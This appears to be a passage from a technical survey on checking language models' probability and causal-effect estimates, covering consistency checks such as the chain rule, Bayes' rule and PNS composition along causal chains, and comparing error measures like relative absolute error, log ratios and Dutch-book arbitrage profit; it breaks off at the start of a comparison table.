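An evaluator cannot tell what caused an error just from seeing that it is large. Renda and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B out of their main comparison because it misread the units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than other models'. An evaluator who saw only the error might have concluded that the model lacked any knowledge of health or finance.

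A model may also have better information than its stated probability reflects. Yamin and colleagues asked their models, in separate conversations, to diagnose the same patients. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the diagnosis contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability did not. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5 to 6% for the other models. For two of those others, the margin of error included zero.

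A small error is ambiguous too, since a model can reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve and predicts that inflation will rise. If the model's training data included commentary from 2022, the prediction may come from that commentary instead of the statement. One test is to give the model only the date and ask for the outcome. Another is to compare versions of a model whose training data end at different times.

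Sometimes a rough idea of the average is enough, without reasoning or detailed recall. On 63 of Plečko and colleagues' harder tasks, always answering with the overall average would have scored 46 out of 100. They note that if this baseline counted as zero, all their models would score close to zero. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), a baseline that gives every subgroup the same central answer scores between 0.848 and 0.915 for accuracy, depending on the question. The models beat it in only 157 of 4,440 subgroup scores.

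Evaluators can measure accuracy only where they know the true value, but users mostly want estimates of things nobody knows yet, and a model that does well on the first may do worse on the second. In OpenEstimate, o4-mini beat estimates based on five records twice as often for health data as for salaries and other job data. The models in *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* learned individual causal links but struggled to combine them into new chains, so a model that estimates two links accurately may still be wrong about the path that joins them.

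## Checking two equivalent estimates against each other

To run the internal check, an evaluator first needs two quantities that must be equal. The simplest such pairs come from the laws of probability.

### Multiplying in either order

By the chain rule, the probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the one. Either can come first, so there are always two ways to calculate the same number. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, illustrate this with a two-word sentence in which each word is either "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

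| Starting with | Probability that this word is "yes" | Probability that the other is then "yes" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second word | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The first word | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Both products should equal the probability that the sentence is "yes yes". Each of the four inputs is possible on its own, but they can't all be right, and the check doesn't show which are wrong. Longer sentences give more comparisons because *n* words have *n*! possible orders, so five words have 120.

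Wagner and colleagues ran this check on pairs of adjacent words in real text. For example, they hid "friends" and "said" in a news article's phrase "A group of friends said they were". They took the model's probability for "friends", revealed that word, and multiplied by the model's probability for "said". Then they repeated the calculation starting with "said". Both products estimate the probability of the same two words in the same context, so they should match.

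They tested 18 models. Seven were masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. The other 11, from the Flan-T5 and Llama 2 families, write from left to right and needed a written instruction to fill a gap. The texts were Wikipedia articles and about 2,000 news articles published after the models' training data ended. They yielded between 11,000 and more than 200,000 word pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

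For each pair, the researchers subtracted the log of one product from the log of the other. They then used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences were symmetric around zero. They rejected symmetry for all 18 models on Wikipedia and for 16 of the 18 on the news.

The test behind these counts detects only whether one order tends to give the higher product. A model whose two products differed tenfold would pass if each order gave the higher product equally often. With 200,000 pairs, even a tiny tendency is enough for a model to fail. The masked models' median discrepancy was close to zero, but their individual discrepancies varied widely. The two models that passed on the news, Llama 2-chat 7B and Flan-T5-xl, may therefore still have given different products for most pairs.

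Wagner and colleagues also report that larger masked models are more consistent than smaller ones, while larger left-to-right models are less consistent. But in their regression table, the spread of discrepancies increases with size for masked models, which contradicts their text, so the effect of size is unclear.

The comparison also works only if the model can follow both versions of the task. The researchers first tried the gap markers built into Flan-T5's model family, but reversing the markers' order lowered the probabilities of all word pairs, apparently because training had always used the normal order. They switched to written instructions, but a left-to-right model can fail to follow those too, and its two products may then differ for reasons that have little to do with probability.

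### Adding up "and", "or" and "not"

The simplest equality between probabilities is for complements: the probability of rain and the probability of no rain must add up to 1. Two events, A and B, give more. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models for six probabilities: A, B, both, A without B, B without A, and at least one of the two. They combined the answers into eight sums that should all equal zero, including:

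- Z1 = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- Z3 = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The eight sums give only three independent equalities, because all six probabilities follow from just three (both, only A, only B).

The experiment used 24 pairs of events. Twelve were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and twelve were about politics and society. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all long superseded. They stated each probability as a number, but the same calculations would work for shares of yes answers. Zhu and Griffiths asked every question once at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, and five times at temperature 1, where the answers vary.

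None of the models was fully coherent. On average, the sums were closer to zero for the larger model in each family and for each model at the lower temperature. The size of the deviation also depended on how many terms a sum adds and subtracts. Z1, which adds two terms and subtracts two, was near zero, while sums that add more terms than they subtract were positive. People's judgments show the same pattern.

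A pull toward 0.5 would explain it. Zhu and Griffiths favor a theory in which a judge draws *N* mental samples of an event and blends them with a prior belief centered on 0.5, whose strength is β. For a judge whose underlying probability is *p*, the average answer is

*Np* / (*N* + 2β) + β / (*N* + 2β)

Here is what happens with *N* = 10 and β = 1 for an invented pair of events:

| | Underlying probability | Average answer |
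|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| B and not A | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.667 |
| **Z1** | 0 | 0 |
| **Z3** | 0 | 0.083 |

Four of the five answers are biased, yet Z1 is zero because the biases cancel. The complement check doesn't detect the bias either, because the judge gives 0.417 to an event with probability 0.40 and 0.583 to its complement, which still add up to 1. An evaluator who relied on these two checks would conclude that the judge was coherent. Z3 detects the bias because it adds two terms and subtracts one. In the extreme case, where a judge answers 0.5 to everything, Z1 is still zero but Z3 is 0.5.

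The results do not prove that models work this way. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, also fits the pattern. They averaged each sum over the 24 pairs, so positive and negative deviations could cancel. Averaging the sizes of the deviations would prevent this, but random variation in the answers would then push the average above zero.

### Updating on evidence

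Bayes' rule is the chain rule rearranged to show how evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a model initially assigns Jane Austen half the probability it assigns William Shakespeare of being someone's favorite author. If it also assigns a certain remark four times the probability coming from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader, the odds after the remark should be two to one in favor of Austen. An evaluator can get the initial odds, the likelihood ratio and the final odds from the model and check whether the first two multiply to give the third.

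Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with token probabilities. In one example, the options are authors' names and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They measured the probability of each name with and without that sentence before it, and the probability of the sentence after each name. The dataset had ten categories like this one, each with 20 pieces of evidence, three conversation histories and at least five options, giving 6,460 comparisons. The models were from five families, had up to 15 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions or chat.

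For each comparison, the researchers calculated the expected update (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio) and the observed update (the change in the logarithm of the odds). Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two. It ranged from 0.477 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.743 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. The coefficient rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906.

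Correlated values need not be equal, so Imran and colleagues also report the slope of observed updates on expected updates, which should be 1, and how often the two had the same direction. The last column of this table converts the slope into the typical shift in the odds when the model's own likelihoods imply a tenfold shift.

| Largest model tested in family | Coefficient | Slope | Same direction | Shift when tenfold is expected |
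|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% | 2.1-fold |
| Pythia | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% | 2.5-fold |
| Falcon 3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% | 2.2-fold |
| Llama 3 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% | 2.9-fold |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% | 3.0-fold |

Even the best model typically changed the odds by a factor of three when its own estimates implied a factor of ten, and about a quarter of its updates went in the wrong direction. An earlier study by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but it measured the size of the error instead of a correlation. Imran and colleagues suspect that this choice of measure explains why the results differ.

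It is also doubtful that Bayes' rule strictly applies to these token probabilities. When the evidence comes first, the text reads "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is Jane Austen." When the author comes first, the two sentences are swapped. People may write one version more often than the other, so a perfect model of written language could fail the check. The masked-word experiment avoids this problem because both orders produce the same text. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether token probabilities reflect a model's beliefs.

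### From a number to words and back

An evaluator can also ask a model to put a probability into words and then, in a separate conversation, ask what number those words mean. If the model describes a 70% chance as "likely", it should translate "likely" back to about 70%.

The match can only be approximate, since there are fewer common phrases than percentages. If a model used ten phrases, each covering ten percentage points, and always translated a phrase back to the middle of its range, it would be off by 2.5 points on average. This is the smallest average error possible with ten evenly spaced phrases.

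The evaluator also needs to know what average error a model would get if it ignored the words. If the starting numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, always answering 50 gives an average error of 25 points, and answering at random gives 33. An average error of 20 points is therefore only slightly better than always answering 50.

### Why the PNS multiplies along a chain

Causal problems have their own equalities. In Candy Party, the true PNS for the whole route from Xinyu to Yasmin equals the product of the true PNS values for its stages. That calculation covered only one set of rules, but Maasch and colleagues prove that the equality holds for a whole class of problems.

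In a chain where X can affect Z only through Y, Y can respond to X in four ways in any one context. Switching X on can make Y happen ("Y follows X") or prevent it ("Y reverses X"). It can also make no difference, because Y happens either way or because Y happens in neither case. Z can respond to Y in the same four ways.

The PNS from X to Z is the share of contexts in which Z follows X. To find it:

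1. If switching X makes no difference to Y, it makes no difference to Z, since X can reach Z only through Y. These contexts add nothing to the PNS.
2. If Y follows X, then Z follows X only when Z also follows Y.
3. If Y reverses X, then Z follows X only when Z reverses Y, because two reversals cancel. Monotonicity rules this out.
4. That leaves the contexts in which Y follows X and Z follows Y. If the background facts behind the two steps are independent, the share of such contexts is the product of the two separate shares.

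So PNS(X to Z) = PNS(X to Y) × PNS(Y to Z).

The published proof uses monotonicity at step 1 as well, on the grounds that an outcome cannot be false when its cause is true. This assumption is much stronger than monotonicity, and the step does not need it, because if Y is the same either way, Z is too.

Independence, however, is essential. Suppose Y follows X in half of all contexts and Z follows Y in half. If a hidden factor makes these the same contexts, Z follows X in 50% of contexts, but the product is 25%. Maasch and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming no unobserved common causes.

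With yes-or-no variables, the Candy Party estimates can be checked against each other without assuming monotonicity. Each estimate is one probability minus another, and these differences multiply along a chain even when monotonicity fails, although they then no longer equal the PNS. Suppose Y follows X in 50% of contexts and reverses it in 10%, while Z follows Y in 40% and reverses it in 10%. The differences are 0.40 and 0.30 for the two steps, and their product, 0.12, is the difference for the whole chain. Multiplying the PNS values of the two steps gives 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, but the true PNS for the chain is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.21.

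Related quantities, such as the probability of necessity, cannot be multiplied in this way. Suppose that at each step the effect happens only if the cause does in a third of contexts, happens regardless in another third, and never happens in the rest. The probability of necessity is then 0.50 for each step, and the product is 0.25. The correct value for the whole chain is 0.20, because it also depends on the probability of sufficiency. An evaluator who multiplied probabilities of necessity would wrongly conclude that a model with correct estimates was inconsistent.

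The rule extends from chains to larger graphs, where each step can be a whole network, provided that every route from X to Z passes through Y. A node like Y is called a cutpoint, because removing it splits the graph in two. The theorem of Maasch and colleagues covers graphs with one starting node, one final node and at least one cutpoint. In these graphs, the PNS from start to finish is the product of the PNS values for the pieces between cutpoints, however complex each piece is.

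### The three comparisons in Candy Party

Celine and Daphne are the cutpoints in Candy Party. Maasch and colleagues reduce the graph of eight guests to these two plus Xinyu and Yasmin, and draw an arrow from each of the four to every later one. Each of the six arrows stands for one PNS. The reduced graph has four paths from Xinyu to Yasmin. One is the direct arrow, and the other three pass through Celine, Daphne or both.

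Their algorithm takes the six estimates and compares them as follows:

1. Compare each estimate with its true value.
2. For each of the three indirect paths, multiply the estimates along the path to get a composed estimate.
3. Compare each composed estimate with the true PNS from X to Y. This is another external check.
4. Compare each composed estimate with the direct estimate from X to Y. This is the internal check.

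This gives twelve errors, six from the first step and three from each of the last two. The evaluator can still run the second and fourth steps without true values.

Suppose a model's estimates are 0.21 for X to C, 0.60 for C to D, 0.22 for D to Y, 0.13 for X to D, 0.12 for C to Y and 0.040 for X to Y. The true PNS from X to Y is 0.028, again assuming a 60% chance that a guest gets too few candies.

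| Path | Composed estimate | Difference from direct estimate | Difference from true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to C to Y | 0.21 × 0.12 = 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| X to D to Y | 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| X to C to D to Y | 0.21 × 0.60 × 0.22 = 0.028 | 0.012 | less than 0.001 |

In their experiments, Maasch and colleagues divide the internal difference by the direct estimate. On that measure, the composed estimates here differ from the direct estimate by 28% to 37%.

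The pattern of failures can help locate a mistake. All three comparisons use the direct estimate, so an error there affects all of them, as in this example. An error in the estimate for C to Y would affect only the first path, one in X to D only the second, and one in C to D only the third. An error in X to C or D to Y would affect two paths. But the pattern is only a clue, because a small bias in every estimate can also make all three comparisons fail, as happened with the mislabeled replies discussed earlier.

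The same six estimates allow two more comparisons, which the algorithm does not make. The estimate for X to D should equal the product of the estimates for X to C and C to D, and the estimate for C to Y should equal the product of those for C to D and D to Y. The true values for X to D and C to Y are both 0.130, more than four times the value for X to Y, so sampling noise is smaller relative to them.

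The number of paths grows quickly with the number of nodes in the reduced graph. With *n* nodes, a path can include or skip each of the *n* − 2 cutpoints, so there are 2^(*n* − 2) paths, counting the direct one. Four nodes give 4 paths and eleven give 512.

Multiplying a few hundred sets of numbers takes very little computation, however. Most of the computation goes into generating the model's responses, and the number of responses needed depends on the number of pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Eleven nodes make 55 pairs, so at the 10,000 responses per pair that Maasch and colleagues used, the evaluator would need 550,000 responses.

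She also doesn't have to check every path. With eleven nodes, ten of the 55 estimates are for single stages and 45 are for longer stretches. If each of the 45 equals the product of the estimates for its stages, all 511 composed estimates must equal the direct one. If she allows a tolerance in each check, this no longer follows exactly, because small errors can build up along a path.

### When the equality is false

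If the evaluator is wrong that the two estimates should be equal, a perfect model will fail the check. An example from Maasch and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. Their graph is linear, so the effect along a path is the product of the numbers on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all paths. Every arrow has the number 1.5.

Two paths of two arrows each lead from the start to a middle node, so the effect of the first half is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The second half has the same form, so its effect is also 4.5. Every path passes through the middle node, so the total effect is 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25.

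Adding one arrow that bypasses the middle node creates a new path of three arrows, which contributes 1.5³ = 3.375 and raises the true total to 23.625. The effects of the two halves are still 4.5 each. If the evaluator overlooks the new arrow and still multiplies the halves, a perfect reasoner's answers will give 23.625 directly and 20.25 by composition. The gap is 14% of the direct answer, which exceeds the 10% that Maasch and colleagues allow in their experiments. A reasoner that also overlooked the arrow would get 20.25 both ways and pass.

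A single extra rule could do much more damage in Candy Party. Suppose Fox were also happy whenever Celine is happy. The true PNS from X to Y would still be 0.028, because Celine's happiness already makes Fox happy through Daphne. But Daphne would no longer be a cutpoint. Making her unhappy would affect Yasmin only if Celine were also unhappy, so the true PNS from D to Y would drop from 0.216 to 0.028. The two compositions that pass through Daphne would come to 0.0036, 87% below the direct value. The composition from Celine straight to Yasmin would still be correct.

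Ambiguous wording can also make two estimates look equivalent when they aren't. In Zhu and Griffiths's sums, "A or B" includes the case where both happen, but in English "or" sometimes excludes it. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and both 0.2. If it interprets "or" as exactly one of the two, its coherent answer for "A or B" is 0.5 instead of 0.7. Z1 is then 0.2, so the model looks incoherent even though its estimates are consistent under that interpretation. Asking for the probability of "A or B or both" would avoid this.

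An evaluator who invents a problem can check whether two estimates really should be equal by running the whole procedure on correct answers before she tests a model. Maasch and colleagues did this with simulated data, and their three compositions converged on the same value as the sample grew. OpenAI's o1 was the only one of their seven models that passed throughout, and they take its success as another sign that they implemented the method correctly. An evaluator can't run this check for a question about a real disease whose causal graph is uncertain. If the two estimates disagree in that case, the model may be inconsistent, or the evaluator may have the wrong graph.

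## Choosing and normalising the error measure

Both checks need an error measure, the function θ in the definitions, and the choice of measure can determine whether an estimate passes. In the worked example of the three paths, one composed estimate differed from the direct estimate by 0.012. That difference is 30% of the direct estimate, three times what Maasch and colleagues allow, though many evaluators would ignore an absolute error that small.

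### The four formulas

Maasch and colleagues define an absolute error (AE) and a relative absolute error (RAE) for each check, in equations G.2 to G.5 of their appendix. In the terms used here:

- External AE = |true value − estimate|
- External RAE = |true value − estimate| / true value
- Internal AE = |direct estimate − composed estimate|
- Internal RAE = |direct estimate − composed estimate| / direct estimate

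The denominator in the internal consistency check is the direct estimate, though this has to be inferred from the rest of the paper. The appendix writes the two estimates with the same symbol, adds a prime to one, and divides by the one without the prime, but it doesn't use the words "direct" and "composed". The algorithm puts the direct estimate in the position that the true value has in the external check, and the caption of the main results plot describes internal consistency as the RAE with respect to the estimated PNS from X to Y.

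### Why small quantities need a relative error

If a guest has a 60% chance of getting too few candies, the true PNS is 0.600 for C to D but only 0.028 for X to Y. An absolute error of 0.028 then gives an RAE of about 0.05 for C to D and 1.0 for X to Y.

Suppose an evaluator used AE with a tolerance of 0.05 for both C to D and X to Y. A model whose answers implied that Xinyu's happiness never affects Yasmin's would have an estimate of 0 for X to Y and would pass, because the true value is about 0.028. The evaluator would need a tolerance below 0.028 to fail this model, which is strict for C to D, where the true value is 0.600. An RAE tolerance of 10% accepts estimates from 0.54 to 0.66 for C to D and from about 0.025 to 0.031 for X to Y.

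Relative errors also suit quantities that are multiplied together. If the estimate for one stage is 10% too high and the others are right, the composed estimate is 10% too high, whichever stage it was. The effect of an absolute error depends on the stage's true value. An error of 0.02 changes the composed estimate by 9% if it is in X to C (true value 0.216), but by 3% if it is in C to D.

Whether to use relative or absolute error depends on what the estimate is for. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, gives an example of each for quantification, the task of estimating what share of a set of items belongs to each class. If a disease causes 0.01% of deaths and the estimate is 1.01%, health officials might wrongly infer an epidemic, while an estimate of 11% for a disease that causes 10% of deaths would do little harm. Both absolute errors are one percentage point,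 but the RAEs are 100 and 0.1. For an airline that overbooks flights, however, only the absolute error matters, because predicting 5% no-shows when the truth is 10% leaves as many seats empty as predicting 15% when the truth is 20%.

One of Maasch and colleagues' main results from Candy Party is that most models' errors grew with the number of guests between cause and effect. But RAE divides the absolute error by the true PNS, which shrinks as guests are added, so RAE would grow even if the absolute error stayed the same. With a constant absolute error of 0.02, RAE would be 0.03 for C to D (no guests in between), 0.15 for X to D (three) and 0.71 for X to Y (six).

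With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's mean RAE was more than ten times higher for six guests than for three. If the chance of too few candies was 0.6, a constant absolute error would raise the RAE only 4.6-fold, so GPT-4o's absolute error would have grown as well. If the chance was 0.3, as the paper's formula implies, a constant absolute error would raise the RAE 37-fold, and the reported figure alone would not show that the absolute error grew.

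### Where RAE breaks down

RAE is undefined when its denominator is zero. In the external check, this happens when the cause has no effect, so the evaluator can't use RAE to confirm that a model's estimate is correct in that case. In the internal check, it happens whenever the direct estimate is zero, even if the true value is not.

RAE is defined but unstable when the direct estimate is just above zero. An estimate from 1,000 contexts changes in steps of 0.001. If the composed estimate is 0.028, the internal RAE is 8.3 for a direct estimate of 0.003, 13 for 0.002 and 27 for 0.001. A single changed answer can therefore double the RAE, and a few values this large can dominate an average.

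The direct estimate can be negative because it is one share minus another. If it is −0.010 and the composed estimate is 0.028, the internal formula as printed gives an RAE of −3.8. A program that only tests whether RAE is at most 0.1 would then pass a badly inconsistent pair. Taking the absolute value of the denominator prevents this, but a negative probability estimate is worth flagging separately.

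RAE also treats large underestimates more leniently than large overestimates. An estimate between zero and the truth can't have an RAE above 1. An overestimate is limited only by the fact that probabilities stop at 1, so if the truth is 0.028, its RAE can reach 34.7. (For true values above 0.5 the imbalance reverses. If the truth is 0.6, the worst overestimate has an RAE of 0.67.)

Average RAE can make a useless model look better than a mediocre one. For the six true values in Candy Party, a model that always answers 0 has an RAE of 1 each time, so its average is 1. A model that always answers 0.173, the median of the true values, has an average RAE of 1.16, mostly because of its large relative error on X to Y.

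Another defect of the internal RAE is that it changes when the two estimates swap places. If the direct estimate is 0.028 and the composed estimate is 0.14, the internal RAE is 0.112 / 0.028 = 4.0. Swapping them gives 0.112 / 0.14 = 0.8, although the disagreement is the same. Near a tolerance of 10% the effect is small, but it can still change whether a pair passes. Estimates of 0.100 and 0.090 pass with an RAE of 0.100 if the direct estimate is 0.100, but fail with an RAE of 0.111 if it is 0.090.

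RAE depends on whether the evaluator asks about an event or its complement. Estimates of 0.028 and 0.14 for an event imply 0.972 and 0.86 for its complement. Dividing the absolute difference by the first estimate gives an RAE of 4.0 for the event and 0.12 for the complement.

### Three measures called RAE

Maasch and colleagues use the name for the error in one quantity divided by that quantity. Two other fields use it for something different.

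In machine learning, relative absolute error (RAE) often means a model's total absolute error over a set of quantities, divided by the total absolute error of a predictor that always guesses the mean of the true values. A score of 1 means the model is no better than that predictor. One small true value cannot make this RAE very large, because the errors are summed over the whole set before dividing. The denominator is zero only if all the true values are equal.

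In quantification, RAE is the error in a class's estimated share divided by its true share, averaged over the classes. A yes-or-no question has two classes, so RAE is the average of the relative errors for yes and no. If the true share of yes is 0.028 and the estimate is 0.056, the relative errors are 1.0 for yes and 0.029 for no, and the RAE is 0.51. Maasch and colleagues would report 1.0 for the same numbers.

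The next table applies all three to the six true values in Candy Party and two models that ignore the question.

| Model's answer to everything | Average RAE, Maasch and colleagues | Average RAE, quantification | RAE, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.74 |
| 0.22 (mean of the true values) | 1.49 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The second model does better under the machine-learning version of RAE, and the first does better under the other two. A reader who sees an RAE without its formula can't tell which model did better.

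The quantification literature also has a standard repair for zeros, called smoothing. The evaluator adds a small number ε to every share, true and estimated, and rescales so that the shares still add up to 1:

smoothed share = (share + ε) / (1 + ε × number of classes)

Sebastiani sets ε to 1 / (2 × number of items), which amounts to adding half an item to each class. With 1,000 items, ε is 0.0005. If the true share of yes is 0 and the estimate is 0.028, the relative error for yes is 0.028 / 0.0005 = 56 instead of undefined.

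But that 56 mostly reflects the choice of ε. With 10,000 items, the same estimate would have a relative error of 560, although it would be no further from the true value. Smoothing keeps a program from crashing on the occasional zero and barely affects larger shares. For example, it changes a relative error of 1.0 at a true share of 0.028 to 0.98. Absolute error is easier to interpret when many true values are zero.

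Sebastiani compares nine measures on eight formal properties. Three matter most here:

- **Relativity:** the same absolute error counts for more when the true share is smaller.
- **Absoluteness:** the same absolute error counts equally whatever the true share.
- **Maximum:** the worst possible score is the same for every problem.

No measure can have both relativity and absoluteness, and none of the nine has maximum together with either of them. RAE has relativity and AE has absoluteness. Dividing RAE by its worst possible value gives it a fixed maximum but destroys relativity, because the worst possible value itself depends on the true shares. Sebastiani would give up the fixed maximum, which leaves RAE for uses like the cause-of-death example and AE for uses like overbooking. (The recommendations near the end of his paper have the two measures the wrong way round, as his own definitions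 and comparison table show.)

Both RAE and AE also have a property he calls impartiality, meaning that overestimating by some amount is as bad as underestimating by the same amount. This is consistent with RAE's leniency toward underestimates, which appears only when we compare ratios. If the truth is 0.028, impartiality makes 0.014 and 0.042 equally wrong. Someone who thinks in ratios would instead say that 0.014 and 0.056 are equally wrong, because one is half the truth and the other is double. No sensible measure can satisfy both, since 0.042 and 0.056 would then also be equally wrong.

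### Measures that treat both estimates alike

The internal check compares two estimates, and there is no reason to favor either, so a measure that doesn't depend on their order is a natural choice. The simplest is the absolute difference divided by the average. For 0.028 and 0.14, it is 0.112 / 0.084 = 1.33. It is defined unless both estimates are zero, and it never exceeds 2 for non-negative estimates. But it equals 2 whenever only one estimate is zero, so it is the same for 0 and 0.001 as for 0 and 0.6.

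Dividing by the larger of the two values has the same strength and weakness, with a maximum error of 1. Sebastiani includes this measure in his comparison and finds that it lacks impartiality. If the truth is 0.10, underestimating it by 0.05 gives an error of 0.50, while overestimating it by 0.05 gives an error of 0.33.

Another option is the log ratio, which is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between two estimates. With natural logarithms, an estimate that is half the true value and one that is double it both score 0.69. With base-10 logarithms, the unit is an order of magnitude, which suits very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this scale for estimates of the probability that a model produces a rare token. For one estimation method, the standard deviation of the errors across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1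 orders of magnitude, depending on the setting.

The log ratio is undefined if either estimate is zero, and a few extreme estimates can dominate the average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors with the log ratio on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. The median error was 1.86 orders of magnitude, the mean was 3.65 and the largest was 142, so the study capped errors at 5 in its main results.

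Unlike a log ratio, a difference in log odds has the same size whether the question is about an event or its complement. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so switching to the complement only reverses the sign of the logarithm. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used this measure to compare models' direct estimates with composed ones.

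Log odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Potash treated any probability below 0.01 as 0.01 and any above 0.99 as 0.99. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 9.6% of answers were at or beyond these limits. He found that changing the limits did not change his conclusions, but he had kept only questions whose true answers were between 0.1 and 0.9. For X to Y in Candy Party, limits like these would hide the difference between estimates of 0.010 and zero.

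The choice among the relative measures hardly matters for small disagreements. For estimates of 0.100 and 0.110, the RAE with the smaller estimate as denominator is 0.100, while the log ratio and the difference divided by the average are both 0.095. The measures diverge when disagreements are large or when the evaluator averages them.

### The profit an arbitrageur could guarantee

Forecasting researchers have measured inconsistency in terms of betting. If a bookmaker offers different prices on the same event, a trader can buy at the low price, sell at the high one and profit whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The size of the bookmaker's guaranteed loss, suitably normalised, then measures the inconsistency. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces this idea to papers by Schervish and colleagues from 2002 and 2003.

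Normalisation is necessary because a bookmaker who never changed his prices could lose an unlimited amount. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) solves this with a market maker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from *a* to *p* earns ln *p* − ln *a* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *a*) if it doesn't.

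Suppose a model gives probabilities *a* and *b* for the same event in two different wordings. The trader moves both prices to a common value *p*, and her total profit is:

- 2 ln *p* − ln *a* − ln *b* if the event happens
- 2 ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *a*) − ln(1 − *b*) if it doesn't

Raising *p* increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is greatest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

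*p* / (1 − *p*) = √[*ab* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))]

and putting this value of *p* back into either line gives the guaranteed profit:

profit = −2 ln[√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))]

In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Any common price between 0.529 and 0.576 guarantees some profit, and the best price, 0.555, guarantees 0.095. If the two probabilities are equal, the profit is zero.

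The same formula works for some composed estimates. For the chain rule, Paleka and colleagues derive a profit of exactly this form, with the product in place of *a* and the direct estimate in place of *b*. Their other checks, such as those for "and" and "or", mostly need a numerical solution, but they all give a profit in the same unit. An evaluator can therefore add up violations of different rules, which would make little sense if some were measured as absolute errors and others as relative errors.

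*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) keeps the prices fixed and instead limits the total stake to one unit. With the same probabilities, 0.7 and 0.4, the trader buys half a unit at 0.4 and sells half a unit at 0.7. She pays 0.20, receives 0.35 and keeps the difference of 0.15, because the payouts cancel. For two estimates of one event, this measure is always half the absolute error, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

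Its advantage is that it covers any number of related events at once. In one example, a model gave a stock's return a 0.4000 probability of falling in one range, 0.3833 of falling in an adjacent range, and 0.8167 of falling in the two combined. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability for the combined range. Trading a third of a unit on each of the three events guarantees a profit of about 0.011. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit equals the size of the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the largest adjustment to any one probability. Asking more questions can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so comparing two models is fair only if they answered the same questions.

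### The violation divided by its expected noise

The second measure of Paleka and colleagues comes from statistics. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the world *n* times and reports the share of simulations in which an event happens. If the event's true probability is *p*, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Two independent estimates of the same event, *a* and *b*, would then differ by chance with a standard deviation of roughly

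√[(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / *n*]

Dividing the difference by this standard deviation shows how surprising it is. Paleka and colleagues leave out *n*, so that the result does not depend on how many simulations we imagine, and add 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero:

violation = |*a* − *b*| / √[*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + 0.001]

For 0.5 and 0.6 this is 0.1 / √0.491 = 0.14.

A composed estimate has a different amount of noise from a single estimate, so it needs a different denominator. For a product *ab* of two independent estimates, *a*(1 − *a*) in the formula becomes *b*²*a*(1 − *a*) + *a*²*b*(1 − *b*). In the worked example, the estimates are 0.21 for X to C and 0.12 for C to Y, and their product is 0.025. The noise term for this product is 0.007. A single estimate with the same value would have a noise term of 0.025, more than three times as much. An evaluator who used the single-estimate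 formula for the product would therefore expect too much noise and understate the violation.

Paleka and colleagues use hypothetical noise and do not estimate how much a particular model's answers vary. Their measure therefore scales disagreements, but it can't show that a given disagreement is larger than that model's own noise.

### The measures side by side

The table compares four pairs of estimates. The second pair has the same difference as the first, and the third has the same ratio as the first. The fourth restates the first pair for the complementary event. All logarithms are natural, and the noise-scaled row treats both estimates as direct.

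| Measure | 0.028 and 0.140 | 0.500 and 0.612 | 0.140 and 0.700 | 0.860 and 0.972 |
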